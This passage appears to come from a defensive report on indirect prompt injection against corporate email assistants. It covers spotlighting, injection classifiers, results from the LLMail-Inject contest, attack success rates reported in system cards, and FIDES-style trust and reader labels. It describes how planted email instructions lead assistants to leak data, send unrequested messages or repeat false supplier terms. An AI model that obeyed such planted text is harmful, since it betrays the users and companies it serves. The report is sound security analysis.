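The researchers tested these defences on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, it replied with the keyword more than half the time. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. In question answering, which is closer to a workplace assistant's job, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Datamarking didn't worsen performance on standard language tests, but encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at them.

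These were 2023 models facing one simple kind of attack, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current assistant. Delimiting also fails if the attacker learns the marker and copies it into their text. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers put markers every eight characters in the sender, subject and body of retrieved emails. They found that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the words that trigger the model, and expected them to work poorly in some languages. The marking was meant to teach the model which text is untrusted, but this finding suggests the model may not be learning that.

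Spotlighting does not protect against false statements, because a model that can read "terms^are^10^days" will still tell the employee that the terms are 10 days.

### Detecting planted instructions

An injection classifier flags or blocks text that contains planted instructions. Microsoft's Prompt Shield, for example, is a classifier trained on a private dataset. A company can also use an LLM judge, a second language model that checks each email for injections. TaskTracker, a research method, compares the main model's internal activity before and after it reads the email and flags a change that suggests the model has taken on a different task.

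All of these can flag legitimate mail. In the contest described below, the organisers set their classifiers to flag fewer than 5% of harmless test messages. At a company that receives 10,000 outside emails a day, a 5% rate would mean 500 false alarms.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant. Participants wrote emails to try to make the assistant send a message the user hadn't asked for. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past the defences and make the assistant send the right text to the right address. On the hardest of four levels, that text had to include a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox.

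The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and used two models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. A second phase with stronger defences followed in March and April. In total, 839 people made 461,640 submissions.

The table shows how each defence did in the main phase. The second column covers teams that attempted the hardest level against GPT-4o-mini. The third covers all four levels and counts only teams that eventually succeeded. For the last column, the organisers reran the detectors on 25,323 attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool.

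| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average attempts before first success | Attacks detected afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | Not reported | Not a detector |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All combined | 16.6% | Not reported | 99.8% (detectors only) |

The LLM judge detected 99.4% of the attacks, yet almost a third of the teams beat it, because they could keep trying without penalty. If each working attack has a 0.6% chance of escaping detection and the outcomes are independent, an attacker who sends 100 of them has a 45% chance of getting at least one through.

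Fewer than 1% of the main phase's submissions got past every stage. Disguising an instruction well enough to escape detection seems to have made the model less likely to follow it. The assistant called its email tool for about 19% of the submissions that the detectors flagged, but for 4% of those they missed.

Some successful emails looked like ordinary office mail. In one, the sender claimed to have an angry boss, asked for a confirmation to go out urgently and promised pizza and beer in return. Aim's EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifiers in a similar way. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest a defence should check who an instruction is addressed to and whether the user asked for the resulting action, instead of matching its wording to known attacks.

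In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed several defences at once, so they couldn't tell which change helped most. The attacks also seem to have become harder to detect. An updated text classifier caught 67.8% of attacks from the main phase but only 48.7% of those from the second.

Participants in the contest had advantages that an outsider usually lacks. They knew what the user would ask and which defences were in place, and they learned how far each submission had got. The contest was also a weak test of retrieval, because the mailbox was small and two of the four levels always included the attacker's email.

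The organisers later replayed contest attacks on other models. Meta SecAlign, which Meta had trained to resist injection, had followed fewer than 5% of the attacks in earlier benchmarks but followed 32% of the contest attacks. Adaptive testing has shown that a defence can stop nearly all known attacks and still fail when attackers adjust to it.

### How often 2026 models follow planted instructions

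Newer models resist these attacks better. GPT-4o followed 58% of the replayed attacks, while GPT-5, released in 2025, followed 22.8%. For models from 2026, the best figures are in system cards, the reports developers publish on their models' tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI both use attacks from contests run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the original contest in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results on 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. Against Opus 5, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Among models from developers other than Anthropic, Meta's Muse Spark did best, at 16.5% within 15 attempts.

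In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts. This isn't comparable with Anthropic's 2.0%, because OpenAI used a different set of 1,810 attacks. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0% on that set and 20.0% on Anthropic's, which suggests that OpenAI's attacks were harder to resist.

The number of attempts matters because an outsider can send more than one email. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios, using an automated attacker that had learned from earlier models and made 200 attempts at each scenario. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, that number would have been about 27. The successes were evidently concentrated in a few scenarios, so a model with a low average can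 still be easy to attack on particular tasks. With "probes", Anthropic's classifiers for incoming text, the attacker succeeded in only four scenarios.

Models' resistance to attack improved quickly during 2026. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, operated a computer through its screen, attackers had a 78.6% chance of succeeding within 200 attempts. In Anthropic's July tests of the same kind of task, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one of 14 scenarios. Neither model had added safeguards, but Anthropic may have changed the test between the two results.

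None of these tests used a company mailbox. They measured what a model did after reading an attack, not how likely the assistant was to retrieve it. The contest attacks tried to cause harmful actions, such as stealing data or moving money, rather than false answers.

### Restricting actions after the model reads outside text

A company can also assume that the assistant will sometimes follow an outsider's instructions, and limit what the assistant can do when that happens. The simplest way is to give it fewer tools. Without a tool for sending email, for example, it can't email a phishing link to the employee's colleagues.

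Asking the user to confirm risky actions is less restrictive. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to ask. In tests with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks did not improve. These tests were not limited to planted instructions. The policy is itself an instruction to the model, so an injection that takes control of the model might override it.

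Software outside the model that checks its actions is harder to override. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines its probes with a classifier that can block dangerous actions. In 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios against Opus 5 without safeguards and in none with auto mode on. But the classifier can misjudge an action it hasn't seen before.

### How FIDES labels information

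FIDES, a research system from Microsoft, uses fixed rules instead of a classifier. It attaches two labels to every piece of data an agent handles (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

When the agent combines two texts, the result is trusted only if both texts are, and only people who may read both may read the result. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two lists of readers, the combined list is

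$$R = R_1 \cap R_2$$

FIDES then applies rules to each action the model requests. One rule allows a consequential action, such as sending an email, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to take it. Another allows the agent to send information only if every recipient is on that information's list of readers, which is much the same as the participant rule that Bhatt and colleagues proposed.

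Suppose the employee in purchasing asks the assistant to compare Acme's latest offer to the company's contract with a rival supplier. The assistant retrieves Acme's email and the contract. Only the employee and a company lawyer may read the contract.

| Text | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Acme's email | Untrusted | Employee, Acme |
| Rival's contract | Trusted | Employee, lawyer |
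| Both together | Untrusted | Employee |

If Acme has hidden an instruction to email it the rival's prices, the model may try to send that email. FIDES blocks it under both rules, because untrusted text influenced the decision and Acme isn't allowed to read the contract. The block works however the instruction is worded, because FIDES doesn't need to detect it.

These rules would also block some legitimate requests. If the employee next asked the assistant to send the contract to the lawyer, an agent with Acme's email in its context couldn't do it. FIDES reduces this problem by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the main model only the variable's name, so the model can send the contract without having read the email.

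When the next step depends on what the email says, a second model with no tools can read the variable and answer in a fixed format, such as "yes" or "no" to whether Acme wants a meeting. A single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so a company may decide to let the main model act on it. Willison proposed using two models this way in 2023, and according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), another research system, CaMeL, also does this.

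### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. By the researchers' corrected scoring, an ordinary agent with no protection carried out 152 of the planted attacks. FIDES carried out 21 without its rules and none with them. An ordinary agent under the same rules also carried out none, so the rules alone were enough to stop these attacks. The variables mainly helped the agent complete more of its legitimate tasks.

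When there was no attack, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks, the ordinary agent with rules completed 42%, and FIDES with rules completed 50%, with the four environments weighted equally. The paper's claim that FIDES completes 8% more tasks is based on the gap between the two agents with rules. FIDES came closest to the unprotected agent on office tasks, where it completed 59% and the unprotected agent completed 75%. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model that used the variables better, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew to 16 percentage points.

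The paper gives two different figures for the loss caused by the variables when the rules are off: 6.3% in its introduction and 23.7 percentage points in its detailed results.

Many of the failures were intentional. In several banking tasks, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocked these tasks because an attacker could have written the file. A purchasing employee who asks an assistant to pay the invoice in a supplier's email makes the same kind of request.

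The perfect security result depended on accurate labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company would have to label its fields without knowing where attacks will come from. FIDES also tracks only the direct movement of information, so an attacker who can see which actions the agent takes may still infer a little from them.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting and Prompt Shields and that it developed FIDES, but doesn't report that Copilot uses FIDES.

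Acme's false payment terms would pass the FIDES rules, which treat an answer to the user as harmless. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious email could also make the second model return an empty summary. A developer could apply the integrity rule to answers, but the assistant then couldn't tell employees what their suppliers had written. FIDES also attaches a label to the final answer, so showing that label might be a better option. The employee would then see that the 10-day figure relied on untrusted text.

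### Blocking outside images and links

To stop stolen data from leaving through an answer, the assistant's application can refuse to load images from outside servers, which closes the route used in GeminiJack. Removing outside links as well closes the route used against Slack AI.

Employees need some links, so vendors usually allow only links to a list of approved domains, though EchoLeak got past such a list. Vendors can instead check what a link contains. Blockchain.News describes an OpenAI feature called Safe Url, which detects when an address would carry data from a conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation or blocks the request.

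These measures cover only data that leaves through an image or link. An agent can also put data in an email, a Teams message or a calendar event that the attacker can read, as in the Miggo attack. Stopping that requires restricting the action itself.

None of this stops a false answer such as "10 days", which contains no image or link to remove. It also doesn't stop an answer that gives a fraudster's phone number as the supplier's, because the employee can call the number without the assistant contacting an outside server.

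### What the index has to record

A system can spotlight everything it retrieves, and an application can block outside images, even if the index doesn't record who wrote each source. But to spotlight only outsiders' text, the system needs a record of where each chunk came from. If it scans items for injections when they arrive, it should also record the classifier version so that it can rescan older mail after an update.

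Rules like those in FIDES require each chunk to have a list of permitted readers and an integrity label. Permission-aware indexes often already hold the list of readers, but they don't necessarily record who wrote the text or whether the company trusts it.

One label per email may be too coarse. Acme controls the subject and body, but the recipient's mail server records when the message arrived. With separate labels, an agent could use the arrival time in a trusted decision without trusting what Acme wrote. Costa and colleagues suggest that DMARC could support a trusted label for the sender's address, but the body would still need its own label.

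The system also has to combine labels when it cuts items into chunks. If one chunk contains an employee's reply and the supplier's quoted message, the whole chunk is untrusted. The label must stay with the text when it is forwarded, copied or summarised.

A company that adds labels to an existing index must also decide how to label old items whose origin it can't establish. If it marks them untrusted, the assistant will refuse many legitimate requests. If it marks them trusted, any instructions outsiders already planted in them will pass the integrity rule.
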